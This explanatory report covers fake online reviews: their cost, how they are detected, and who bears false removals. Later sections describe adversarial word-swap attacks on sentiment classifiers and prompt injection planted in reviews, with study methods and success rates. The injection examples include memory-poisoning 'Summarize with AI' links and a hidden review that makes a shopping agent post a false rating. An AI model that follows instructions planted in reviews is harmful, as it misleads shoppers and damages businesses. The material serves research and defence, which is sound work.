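A fake five-star review on Amazon costs the kettle's seller about $17, which 1.1 extra sales would cover. If Amazon deleted half of these reviews before they had any effect, each remaining review would cost about $34 and need 2.2 extra sales to break even. If it deleted nine in ten, each would cost about $172 and need 11 extra sales. Sellers with thin margins would give up first, because they already need the most extra sales to cover the cost.

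Checking more signals has a similar effect, because avoiding one can make a fake-review campaign slower, more expensive or less useful. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) simulated the contest between attacker and detector in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*. They used the long review histories of 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants. A program played the attacker and tried to raise a product's rating or ranking without setting off chosen alarms for signs such as a jump in the number of reviews, a sudden change in the average rating or an unusual mix of stars.

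In more than 70% of the periods it tried, the simulated attacker found a way to avoid a few alarms and still raise the ratings noticeably. But if it also had to keep the mix of star ratings looking normal, it had to post some negative reviews of the product it was meant to promote, and each fake review achieved little. Ge and colleagues found no worthwhile way to avoid many of the alarms at once.

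Detection was weakest for new products because a platform has little history to compare with. For example, 60% of the kettle's reviews have five stars, and its seller needs 27 fakes. The chance that 27 genuine reviews in a row would all have five stars is about one in a million. If the kettle had only 40 reviews, the seller would need three fakes, and three genuine reviews in a row would all have five stars 22% of the time.

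Platforms can adapt too, by training detectors on many kinds of attack. Ge and colleagues did this with simulated attacks, so that platforms wouldn't need to guess which one an attacker would choose. Against a random mix of attacks, their detector achieved an AUC of 0.93 on Amazon and 0.80 on Yelp, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An alternative that trained a separate detector for each attack and always used the most suspicious result reached only 0.74 on Amazon, because it gave too much weight to harmless oddities. But against the most effective attack, the detector trained on varied attacks fell to 0.74 on Amazon and 0.71 on Yelp. The same program generated the attacks for training and testing, so a broker with a new method might evade detection more often than these figures suggest.

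Brokers have changed how they sell reviews. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator announced its largest investigation of fake reviews so far, into two websites that had served about 100 businesses. The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026) reports that customers could buy packages of reviews for the sites to post periodically instead of all at once. The provider admitted generating the text, recruiting and paying people to post it, and taking steps to make the reviews look authentic. The reviews went to Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Trustpilot and other platforms.

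Packages of reviews cost S$139 to S$219, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). The provider replaced any reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the order, so the provider bore the cost of those removals instead of the customer. It presumably expected most orders to lose less than 30%, or charged enough to cover the losses.

Checking purchase records makes it harder for strangers to post fake reviews, but it is less of an obstacle to a business that already holds its customers' details. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes a Singapore car-care firm that posted fake five-star reviews for two years, some under the names of real customers. The regulator began investigating after one customer discovered a review she hadn't written, and seven others confirmed the same had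 happened to them. A check that only matched names against a customer list would have approved these reviews. ICPEN's *CCCS Takes Action Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) reports that the car website considered asking customers to confirm reviews by text message or email. A cheating firm would then have to control its customers' phones or inboxes, or set up new ones.

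Prices give a rough idea of whether platforms are getting ahead of fake-review sellers. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, that had used two suppliers of fake reviews. *Inside Singapore’s fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) described listings that offered S$1 to S$2 a review. Some of these figures may be what a reviewer earns rather than what a business pays. But even S$5 is roughly £3, no more than the cheapest reviews Which? found in 2022. Four years of better detection don't seem to have made fake reviews expensive on sites where people can post without buying anything.

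### When fakes are rare, more removals are mistakes

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. It sounds accurate, but the share of its removals that are correct depends on how many fakes there were to begin with. For a million reviews:

| | If 10% are fake | If 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Genuine reviews | 900,000 | 980,000 |
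| Fake reviews removed | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Genuine reviews removed | 18,000 | 19,600 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 83% | 48% |

In general, if b is the share of reviews that are fake, c the share of fakes caught and f the share of genuine reviews wrongly flagged,

share of removals that are correct = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f]

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but when only 2% of reviews are fake, the 2% of genuine reviews it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of fakes it catches. If a platform drives brokers away, a larger share of its removals will therefore be mistakes unless it also becomes more cautious. To keep 83% of removals correct when 2% of reviews are fake, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.37%.

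The platform can't easily tell when it removes genuine reviews. If 10% of reviews were fake, it would remove 108,000 and might announce them all as fake, because it doesn't know which 18,000 were genuine.

Platforms can reduce these errors by being stricter only where fakes are likely. Kaghazgaran and colleagues suggest finding the targeted products first, then giving them extra identity checks or more human moderators. Ge and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual reviews. They multiplied each review's suspicion score by the score for the period in which it appeared, which made an existing detector better at identifying fakes. However, an honest customer who happens to buy a targeted product during a fake-review campaign becomes more likely to have their review removed.

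### Who bears the false positives?

A false positive, in which a platform deletes a genuine review, directly harms the customer who spent time writing it and the shoppers who would have read it. It also harms the business if the review was favourable, but it does not harm the brokers who sell fake reviews.

Wrongly deleting a few genuine reviews has little effect on a large business. At a false positive rate of 2%, the kettle would lose about seven of its 360 genuine reviews, which would barely change its average. But the mistakes can affect some businesses more than others. A new café might have ten genuine reviews, nine with five stars and one with one star, for an average of 4.6. Suppose five of the five-star reviews were posted on the same Saturday evening, after an advertisement brought in a crowd. If the platform mistakes those five for paid reviews and deletes them, the café loses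 half its reviews and its average falls to 4.2. The same rule would have almost no effect on an established chain, which normally gets five reviews in an evening.

Some honest customers are also more likely than others to match a suspicious pattern, such as people who rarely write reviews, share a computer or received the product as a present. If their opinions differ from those of frequent reviewers, removing their reviews will bias what a business learns from the rest, even if all of those are genuine.

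Reports from users can introduce a different bias. Businesses flagged 601,000 Trustpilot reviews in 2024 for breaking the site's rules, while consumers flagged 92,000, according to TechInformed. Some of the businesses were surely reporting real abuse, but a business has much more reason to report an honest complaint than fake praise of itself. A platform that accepted reports too readily would therefore delete criticism more often than praise.

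Being too cautious about removing reviews can also harm businesses. A sole trader told Which? that fake profiles had left 11 negative reviews on his Facebook page, taking his rating from five stars to below three overnight. Some of those profiles had also recommended Gold Lion Labs. His customers reported the reviews, but Facebook told them the reviews didn't break its rules. A month after Which? contacted it, Facebook had taken no action.

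Platforms can limit both kinds of harm by using milder measures than deletion when the evidence is weak, such as holding a review back while they ask for a receipt, or publishing it without counting it in the average. When the evidence is stronger, they can restrict the account, as Google did to more than 782,000 accounts on Maps in 2025, according to Samantaray. Providing proof takes an honest buyer a few minutes, while a broker has to spend the same few minutes on every account, plus whatever it takes to get a convincing receipt. However, some honest buyers won't bother, and those with only a mild opinion of the kettle are probably the most likely to give up.

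## Can changing a few words make a program misread a review?

It can, at least in the laboratory, where researchers have made a good sentiment classifier give the opposite label to almost any Yelp review by changing fewer than one word in ten. Language models are harder to fool this way, and many of the altered reviews no longer mean quite what the originals did. It is also unclear who would gain much from this, since a rival who wants a product to look bad can simply invent a complaint, which the classifier will correctly label as negative.

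### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be a review, x′ an altered version of it and f the classifier. The altered version is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x), and x′ means the same to a reader as x

A program can easily check whether altering a review changed its label, but only people can really judge whether the meaning changed. Because an attack may try thousands of versions, researchers use a program to estimate how similar each one is to the original. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) required Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is the estimated similarity between the original text x and the altered text x′, and ε is the lowest score they accept. Lowering ε makes the attack easier but allows altered texts that are less similar to the original.

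The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small to see. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues point out that in text, readers can notice any changed letter or word, and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attacks on text are therefore usually required to preserve the meaning, even though the change is visible.

### What the attacker can see

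An attacker with full access to the kettle classifier could look up its weights and see that "leaks" counts for −1.9. With a neural network, the attacker would instead calculate how the output responds to small changes in each word's representation. Researchers call an attack that uses this kind of access a white-box attack. People outside a company can carry one out too, because anyone can download a free classifier like SiEBERT.

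In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the results. A probability is more useful to the attacker than a label, because it shows whether a change helped even when the label stayed the same. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, say that most commercial services return only the label. Their attack first swaps words at random until the label changes, then searches for a version with fewer changes.

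A seller's rival usually can't submit texts to the seller's dashboard, and would have to test altered reviews on other models instead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *SEP-Attack*. Their program changes more words than the limit allows, restores the original words where the change matters least, and picks the versions most likely to fool a model it has never queried. It did better than earlier methods, including against services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. But Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of several versions works, and someone posting a single review gets only one try.

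### Finding the words that matter

Jin and colleagues' method, TextFooler, is a black-box attack that uses probabilities. It measures how important each word is by removing it and seeing how far the classifier's confidence falls. For a negative review that the classifier still labels negative without the word w,

importance of w = P(negative) for the whole review − P(negative) without w

The kettle review, "Sturdy kettle, but the lid leaks. Disappointing.", gives these results:

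| Word removed | Sum | P(negative) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.3 | 0.91 | |
| leaks | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| disappointing | −0.7 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| sturdy | −3.5 | 0.97 | −0.06 |

TextFooler starts with the most important word and tries up to 50 near-synonyms. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by the similarity score. If any of the remaining words change the label, it keeps whichever of those is closest in meaning. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

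In the kettle review, the first word to replace would be "leaks". If "dribbles" has a weight of 0 because hardly any reviewer in the training data used it, swapping it in raises the sum from −2.3 to −0.4 and P(positive) from 0.09 to 0.40, so the label is still negative. If "underwhelming" has a weight of −0.4, putting it in place of "disappointing" raises the sum to +0.8 and P(positive) to 0.69. The review now reads, "Sturdy kettle, but the lid dribbles. Underwhelming." The classifier labels it positive, though any shopper would still recognise a complaint about the lid.

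The attack depends on which words are replaced. A classifier got only 11.5% of film-review sentences right when Jin and colleagues replaced the most important words, compared with 68.3% when they replaced the same share of words at random.

### Results on older classifiers

Zhu and Woo (2018), in *Adversarial Product Review Generation with Word Replacements*, made an early attempt to reverse the labels of Amazon reviews by replacing words with synonyms. In their preliminary results, the performance of a leading neural network of the time fell.

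TextFooler produced much more detailed results a year later. Jin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts from each of several collections. Their strongest target was BERT, an early transformer, which they had fine-tuned for each task:

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
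| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Film-review sentences | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |

The attack reversed the label of about 93% of the Yelp reviews that BERT had classified correctly, typically by changing about 21 words.

The attack also needed hundreds of queries per review to the target classifier. Altered texts often failed to fool other classifiers. When Jin and colleagues gave IMDB reviews that had fooled one of their three models to the other two, those models labelled between 75% and 90% correctly. An attacker who practises on a model other than the target will therefore fail most of the time, unless a method like SEP-Attack raises the success rate.

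Deleting words can also make a program misread a review. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, lowered an older network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 97% to 54% by deleting about 1% of the words. They made 10,000 versions of 100 reviews and used a second network to pick the 100 versions most likely to succeed. The drop therefore shows what a selective attacker can do, and it overstates how easily deletions cause a program to misread an ordinary review.

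These results still matter because people still use models of this kind. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) labelled app-store reviews with a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) already fine-tuned on tweets. A company that set up a classifier a few years ago and never replaced it may well be using something similar.

### Results on language models

Early language models were also easy to mislead. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) found that synonym swaps cut the accuracy of a ChatGPT-based classifier on Amazon reviews from 89% to 58%. Replacing letters with lookalike characters cut it to 65%. Synonym swaps reduced accuracy more on short film-review sentences than on the longer Amazon reviews, probably because each word matters more in a short text.

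Guo and colleagues compared BERT with three language models on 500 Yelp reviews. Their attack saw only the label and could make at most 200 queries per review:

| Model | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| A small variant of GPT-4o | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The GPT-4o variant was the hardest to fool and required far more changes. An attacker had to change 22.3% of the words, or about 34 in a review of average length, which gives a reader many chances to notice something odd.

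Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the Yelp reviews they had altered to fool BERT. It labelled 94.7% of them correctly, compared with 98.4% of the originals. Text designed to fool an old classifier therefore rarely fools a better one, although an attack designed for the better one can still work.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite whole texts. One model explains why the target model gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds and costs about $0.07 per text with GPT-4o. Depending on the task, it succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. An older method based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrasing never succeeded on more than 1.2% of texts.

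The tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, so these figures may not apply to sentiment. Guo and colleagues did fool a GPT-4o variant about half the time with synonym swaps, but their attack could try 200 versions and change a fifth of the words. Testing many versions or rewriting the text skilfully can still work on language models, though crude swaps no longer work well.

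Newer models also react to small changes in their input. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the questions in general benchmarks, and the most damaging kind of change lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of change, the largest losses were 2.6 and 5.1 points, respectively. The changes weren't chosen to target each model's weak points, so an attacker who searched for those would probably do more damage.

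It is unclear how often attacks would fool the leading models of late 2026 on product reviews. Rajiv and colleagues, for example, tested their models only on unaltered reviews. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that attackers will need to change more words as models improve. But Sultana and colleagues expect rewriting attacks to get stronger, because attackers can use the better models too.

### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

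The main objection to research on word-swap attacks is that the swaps often change a review's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT. They combined the answers with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. On this view, the attacks don't show that BERT misreads sound reviews, because the attackers had changed what the reviews said.

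The more words are swapped in a review, the more likely it is that readers will find at least one swap unacceptable. If readers accept 80% of individual swaps, and each swap is independent of the others, the chance that all 21 swaps in a typical altered Yelp review are acceptable is 0.8²¹, or about 1%.

But a review can lose some of its exact meaning and still be an obvious complaint. For sentiment analysis, what matters is whether readers would still give the text its original label. Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement between people's labels for original and altered film-review sentences. Guo and colleagues' ten volunteers gave altered IMDB reviews the right label 90.6% of the time, but only 70.4% for altered film-review sentences. The objection that word swaps change the meaning is therefore strongest for short texts, including many product reviews, where a few bad swaps can destroy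 the opinion.

Some swaps are plainly wrong. In one TextFooler example, "paper thin supporting characters" became "paper lean favours qualities", which hardly means anything. Others are fluent but change the opinion slightly. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) illustrates its method with a complaint about an audio product whose only "good thing" is that it is easy to set up. Changing "good" to "fantastic" leaves the review negative but adds some praise.

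Language models can make the same mistake when they rewrite a text. Sultana and colleagues admit that their rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals; one rewrite replaced an insult with "this person". A classifier that no longer labels such a text offensive may be right. It may also be right to label a review neutral if a rewrite has changed "the lid leaks" to "the lid could seal a little better".

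An altered text might also keep its meaning but look suspicious. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people thought that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts and 21% of the originals. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked people to rate texts from 1 (confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (confident that a computer had altered it). Altered film-review sentences averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05. TextFooler's sentences averaged 2.24, which wasn't statistically different from the originals.

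The two results are compatible, because most readers in Tonni and colleagues' study had some doubt but few were sure. They gave 71% of the altered sentences a score of 2 or more, but only 27% a score of 4 or 5. The readers also knew that a computer had altered some of the sentences. Shoppers don't expect this and are used to clumsy reviews, so they would probably be less suspicious.

Attackers can also choose better replacements. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared attacks on several kinds of model, including those that rank search results. Some word swaps produced nonsense, but when a language model suggested words that fitted the sentence, the altered texts were much more readable and still fooled the models. The objection is a good reason to distrust the success rates from 2019, but it doesn't show that a careful attack is impossible.

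### Why not just write a false complaint?

Disguised wording is worth the effort only if someone needs people and programs to understand the same text differently. Someone who wants to mislead both can use an ordinary fake review. The kettle's seller, for instance, can't edit customers' complaints but could buy positive reviews, which would raise both the star rating and the sentiment score.

A rival might post complaints that a kettle's lid leaks, worded so that shoppers understand them but the maker's sentiment program misreads them. If eight of a week's ten complaints were disguised this way, the maker would count only two and see no reason to inspect the latest batch. But any program that reads star ratings would still count a one-star review as negative, and a five-star review would escape notice but raise the kettle's average. The maker would also see sales fall if the complaints put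 shoppers off. The rival would gain a delay at most, and would have to guess which classifier the maker uses.

Changing words to fool the program makes more sense for text without star ratings, such as emails and support messages, but shoppers don't see those. An employee whose bonus depends on the sentiment of customer feedback might have a motive to disguise complaints before the program reads them. But an employee with that much control over the text could also leave the complaints out.

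Getting past an automatic filter is a more plausible reason. A site may use a program to block abuse, advertising or suspected fakes, and a blocked review achieves nothing. The attacker also gets some feedback by seeing whether the post appears. But searching this way for wording that gets through is expensive. At the £4 per review that the cheapest brokers charged in 2022, 200 attempts would cost £800. Guo and colleagues also note that posting many similar texts can expose an attacker.

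An attacker would need much less effort to practise on a different model from the one they want to fool. Sultana and colleagues took texts that had fooled one model and gave them to classifiers that had not been used in the attack, and 68% to 100% of the texts fooled those classifiers too. A spammer could use this method to get an advertisement into a review section.

A person may be able to mislead a program by rewording a review, without using any software. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded statements to mislead a classifier that labeled them truthful or deceptive. The classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, fell to 0.77 after the language models' changes and 0.59 after the people's. The statements weren't product reviews, but the result suggests that a fake-review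 detector relying on text alone would be easy to defeat. Paid reviewers have little need to do this, though, and rewording a review wouldn't hide a suspicious account.

None of these studies documents such an attack on a real review site. Tonni and colleagues mention reviews written to get past a filter, but only as a hypothetical example. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, because the researchers were running experiments and weren't looking for real cases. A company that misread a disguised complaint would also have little reason to check it again. Even so, these attacks take effort and gain little, so it is reasonable to worry about them much less than about ordinary fake reviews.

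### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, a company attacks its own classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains the classifier again. Jin and colleagues tried this with BERT on film-review sentences. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. The attack still succeeded on most sentences.

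Hauser and colleagues got much better results by training BERT on data resembling the attacks and adding a processing step. Together, these cut the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%. That supports their view that the attacks mostly relied on poor substitutions, which a defence can be trained to counter. More natural rewrites might be harder to stop.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. The film-review training set has about 9,000 sentences, and attacking each one at 166 queries would take about 1.5 million queries before retraining started. Adversarial training can also make the classifier worse at recognising real opinions if altered sentences keep their original labels when people would now label them differently. A company that rents a language model may not be able to retrain it.

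### Cleaning the input

A company can also try to undo the changes before classifying a review. Replacing lookalike characters with standard letters takes little computation and should do little harm in English. Correcting spelling is riskier because a program may change dialect or trade terms. It also doesn't reverse the substitution of a correctly spelled synonym such as "dribbles".

*Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) describes a more general method. The program makes several copies of each sentence in a review. In each copy, it picks words at random and corrects their spelling, swaps them for synonyms or deletes them. It then classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. The random changes are meant to weaken the effect of an attacker's chosen word by altering the words around it, or to swap it back to the original, such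 as "leaks".

Voting amplifies whichever label the randomly changed copies of a review tend to get. If each of 11 copies independently has a 60% chance of getting the right label, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes fix more than half of the misread copies. It also takes 11 classifications instead of one, and a random deletion can remove the "not" from an honest review.

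Sultana and colleagues tested three defences against their rewriting attacks, and none worked well:

| Defence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag text with unusually high perplexity | Missed 77% to 100% of the altered texts | Set to flag at most 1% of unaltered texts |
| Ask a language model whether someone has manipulated the text | Missed 92% to 100% | Wrongly flagged up to 32% of unaltered texts |
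| Paraphrase the text before classifying it | Stopped 0% to 40% of the attacks | Another language-model request for every text |

Perplexity failed to distinguish the rewritten texts from ordinary ones because they were just as natural. Paraphrasing worked best on spam and did almost nothing against hateful messages, partly because language models tend to tone these messages down when paraphrasing them. If product reviews were paraphrased, the same tendency could soften honest complaints and make a product look better than its customers think it is.

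The most practical defence against word swaps may be to run a second, better model and have a person read the reviews on which the two models disagree. BERT correctly labelled 97.0% of the Yelp reviews in Jin and colleagues' test, and GPT-4o correctly labelled 98.4% of those in Guo and colleagues' test. At those rates, the two would disagree on at most 4.6% of unaltered reviews, or about 18 out of 400, which a person could read in a few minutes. They would disagree on nearly all the reviews that someone had altered to fool BERT alone. A company could use only the better model, but it would then not notice a review that fooled that model.

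## What happens when a language model summarises reviews or recommends products?

A review that misleads a sentiment classifier produces one wrong label, which hardly matters among a kettle's 400 reviews. A language model that summarises those reviews usually receives many of them as one long text, along with a request to summarise them. If one review contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from whoever asked for the summary. This is called prompt injection, and a single successful review can change the whole summary the shopper reads.

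Logistic regression only adds up the weights of words, so it can't follow an instruction. Language models are trained to follow written instructions, and they have no fully reliable way to distinguish a company's request from a stranger's review.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes product reviews as one of ten case studies. It describes an application that searches an online shop for a type of product, such as toasters, and uses reviews to summarise each product's benefits and downsides. The application can't buy or change anything in the shop, but an attacker could still profit by posting a review that leads the application to promote one product or discredit the others.

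### One review's route to a recommendation

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to recommend a kettle. A program collects whatever reviews of several kettles the shopping sites allow. There are usually too many to use, so a search program retrieves the ones that best match the question, and another program may reorder them and drop the lowest-ranked. The assistant's software then combines the remaining reviews, the shopper's question and its own instructions into one text, and the language model uses it to write an answer. If the review "Sturdy kettle, but the lid leaks. Disappointing." is included, the model may mention the lid or recommend a different kettle.

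A review with an injected instruction takes the same route. The kettle's seller might want the summary to leave out the leaking lid, while a rival might want the assistant to advise against the kettle altogether. Either way, the site has to publish the review, the search has to retrieve it and the model has to follow it:

P(success) = P(published) × P(retrieved, if published) × P(followed, if retrieved)

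If each of the three probabilities were 50%, the attack would work one time in eight. Experiments that put the altered text straight into the model's input measure only the last probability, so they overstate the chance that a real attack would work. An attacker can raise that chance by posting more reviews, but this costs more and is riskier.

### How much AI answers rely on reviews

The largest available count of the sources cited in AI answers comes from Seer Interactive's *Study of 800K AI Responses*. The marketing agency asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 15,783 questions, mostly in March 2026, and analysed 804,491 answers covering 1,926 brands. Review sites made up 14% of the sources cited. Their share was 1.5% for general questions, such as which home security companies are best, and 24% for questions about whether to choose a particular brand. Reviews therefore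 seem to matter most when someone is close to buying.

Trustpilot commissioned the study and has an interest in the result because it offers businesses features to help them show up in AI search (Trustpilot, 2026). The best-known and weakest finding is that brands without an active Trustpilot profile had a median "citation rate" of 1%, compared with 53.5% for brands with a minimal one. But Seer Interactive seems to have counted answers in which a brand appeared alongside a Trustpilot citation, so a brand with no Trustpilot page would score close to zero even if AI assistants recommended it constantly.

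A more meaningful comparison is between brands with similarly strong websites. Among these, brands that actively managed their profiles and had many reviews scored 6 percentage points higher than those with moderately active profiles. Seer Interactive acknowledges that even this gap could reflect bigger marketing budgets. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) adds that the findings don't establish a direct link between visibility on review sites and sales.

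Seer Interactive found that when ChatGPT cited Trustpilot, it used the site's score or star rating in 59% of answers. A seller who buys five-star reviews can therefore influence AI answers through the rating alone, without prompt injection. Seer Interactive attributes 28% of ChatGPT's Trustpilot citations to the model's training data rather than to a search. If that is right, a fake review could keep affecting answers after Trustpilot deleted it. Seer Interactive also says that a model can pick out a single negative review and amplify it, and that this happened to the agency itself.

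People may not check a language model's answers against the reviews. Business Quarter reports a survey of 504 UK consumers who rely on reviews when shopping. Of those who use AI to research purchases, 88% said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review platforms.

### Attempts to influence AI recommendations

Companies have already tried to plant instructions in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this instruction could favour the company in later conversations.

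All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools had made the technique easy to copy. Ordinary companies are evidently willing to try this, just as they are willing to buy fake reviews. But Microsoft doesn't report how often the attempts worked, and says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

These attempts used links, so they don't show that anyone is injecting instructions through reviews. Microsoft warns separately that comments and user reviews can contain injected instructions even on trustworthy sites. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may also treat strangers' posts there as reliable.

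*ObliInjection* (2025) tested injection through reviews in the laboratory, using a language model that summarised Amazon reviews. A program optimised the wording of the injected text in advance. The attack got the model to call a product useless, average or amazing, as the attacker chose, in about 98% to 99% of cases. A real attacker would also have to get the text past the site's filters and into the model's input.

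An assistant that can act on a shopper's behalf could do more damage. In one scenario from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such assistants, a shopper asks the assistant to write a product review based on other customers' reviews. Text hidden in one of those reviews is meant to make the assistant post a low rating with false safety claims. The fake review would come from a real customer's account, possibly one with a long history and a record of the purchase, so the behavioural checks that platforms use against paid reviewers would have little to detect.

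### When an injection backfires

An injected instruction can also hurt the product it is meant to promote. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) asked language models to rank wireless earbuds using 40 Korean documents from blogs, product pages and expert reviews. Paeng altered one of the four documents about the target product, a pair of earbuds by the lesser-known brand Edifier. Paeng ran more than 4,500 trials with seven models and mainly measured how often the target appeared in the top two.

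| Model | Unaltered | Persuasion only | Injection only | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The injection made GPT-4o-mini recommend the target more often. Three newer GPT models, which Paeng tested with the injection in a longer document, also recommended the target far more often. With Claude Opus 4.6, the same injection cut the target's appearances from 54% to 8%. The model answered every time but ranked other brands higher, so a shopper would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

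Edifier was worse off with the altered document than without it, which suggests that Opus did more than ignore the document. Paeng tested this by replacing it with a review of another brand and leaving the other three documents about Edifier unchanged. The target then appeared in the top two 28% of the time, compared with 0% when the altered document was present with both the injection and the added persuasion.

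The evidence for this is weaker with Sonnet. It scored 8% with the injection alone, the same as with the document removed, so it may just have ignored the altered text. The combined version lowered the score to 2%, but that is only three fewer trials out of 50.

Paeng suggests that Claude's safety training leads the model to penalise the whole brand once it detects manipulation. The penalty doesn't seem to extend to other brands, since Edifier's results didn't change significantly when Paeng put the injection in a document about Apple's earbuds instead. But Paeng concedes that a simpler reaction to certain keywords would produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't isolate safety training from other differences between the models.

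### Using an injection against a rival

If an injection makes a model avoid a brand, a rival could plant one in a text about that brand. Reviews would suit this attack because a rival can't edit the maker's website but can post a review of the product. The maker might never learn why AI assistants had stopped recommending its product. Anyone who found the injection would probably blame the maker, because the injection would seem meant to promote the product.

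The attacker would need to know which model shoppers use, though, because the text that cut the target's appearances by 46 percentage points with Opus raised them by 23 points with GPT-4o-mini.

Paeng describes this attack only as a technical possibility. A single researcher ran the experiment on one type of product in one language. All 40 documents went straight into the model's input, without a retrieval step that might have left out the altered one. That document had 3,562 characters before it was altered, compared with 48 in the short kettle review, and a model might react differently to an injection among hundreds of brief reviews. Each result for Opus comes from 50 trials, so the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 7%.

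The suppression also varied by brand. With Opus, the combined version lowered Apple's appearances from 76% to 42%. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, but that drop could be chance. Newer models have since replaced the ones Paeng tested and may treat injections differently, so the result is weak evidence about current models, though it is a good reason to test them for this side effect.

### Does the injected text reach the model?

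Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested whether injections survive the steps before a model recommends products. They built a complete system using product titles and descriptions from Amazon. A search program retrieved ten products, a language model reordered them and kept five, and the same model then recommended three. The researchers altered the description of a product that had ranked tenth, put it back in the collection and ran the search again.

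The researchers compared seven attacks of three kinds. One added a fixed instruction to override the model's task. Three used a second language model to write and refine the text, and three computed strings of characters from the target model's internal workings.

| Injected text | Retrieved | Reached the final step | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Written by a language model | 88–95% | 43–68% | 40–54% |
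| Computed from the model's internals | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

On average, about a fifth of the altered products dropped out at retrieval. Products with the fixed instruction dropped out most often, because the instruction diluted the words that matched the shopper's search. Only 21% of them reached the final step, but the model recommended nearly three quarters of those. When the researchers skipped retrieval, as earlier studies did, the fixed instruction succeeded 44% of the time.

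Text written by a language model did much better because it stayed relevant to the search. One of these attacks worked slightly more often with retrieval than without it, because its text repeated the shopper's query several times and ranked higher in the search. Retrieval therefore helps filter out crude injections, but it can help an attacker who writes text to rank well in the search.

Yin and colleagues used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to attack. Their system also had no ratings, sales figures or customer reviews, any of which could make a poor product harder to promote. On the other hand, an assistant that has narrowed its choice to a few kettles may load all the recent reviews of each, so an injected review would skip most of the filtering.

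### Persuasion without an instruction

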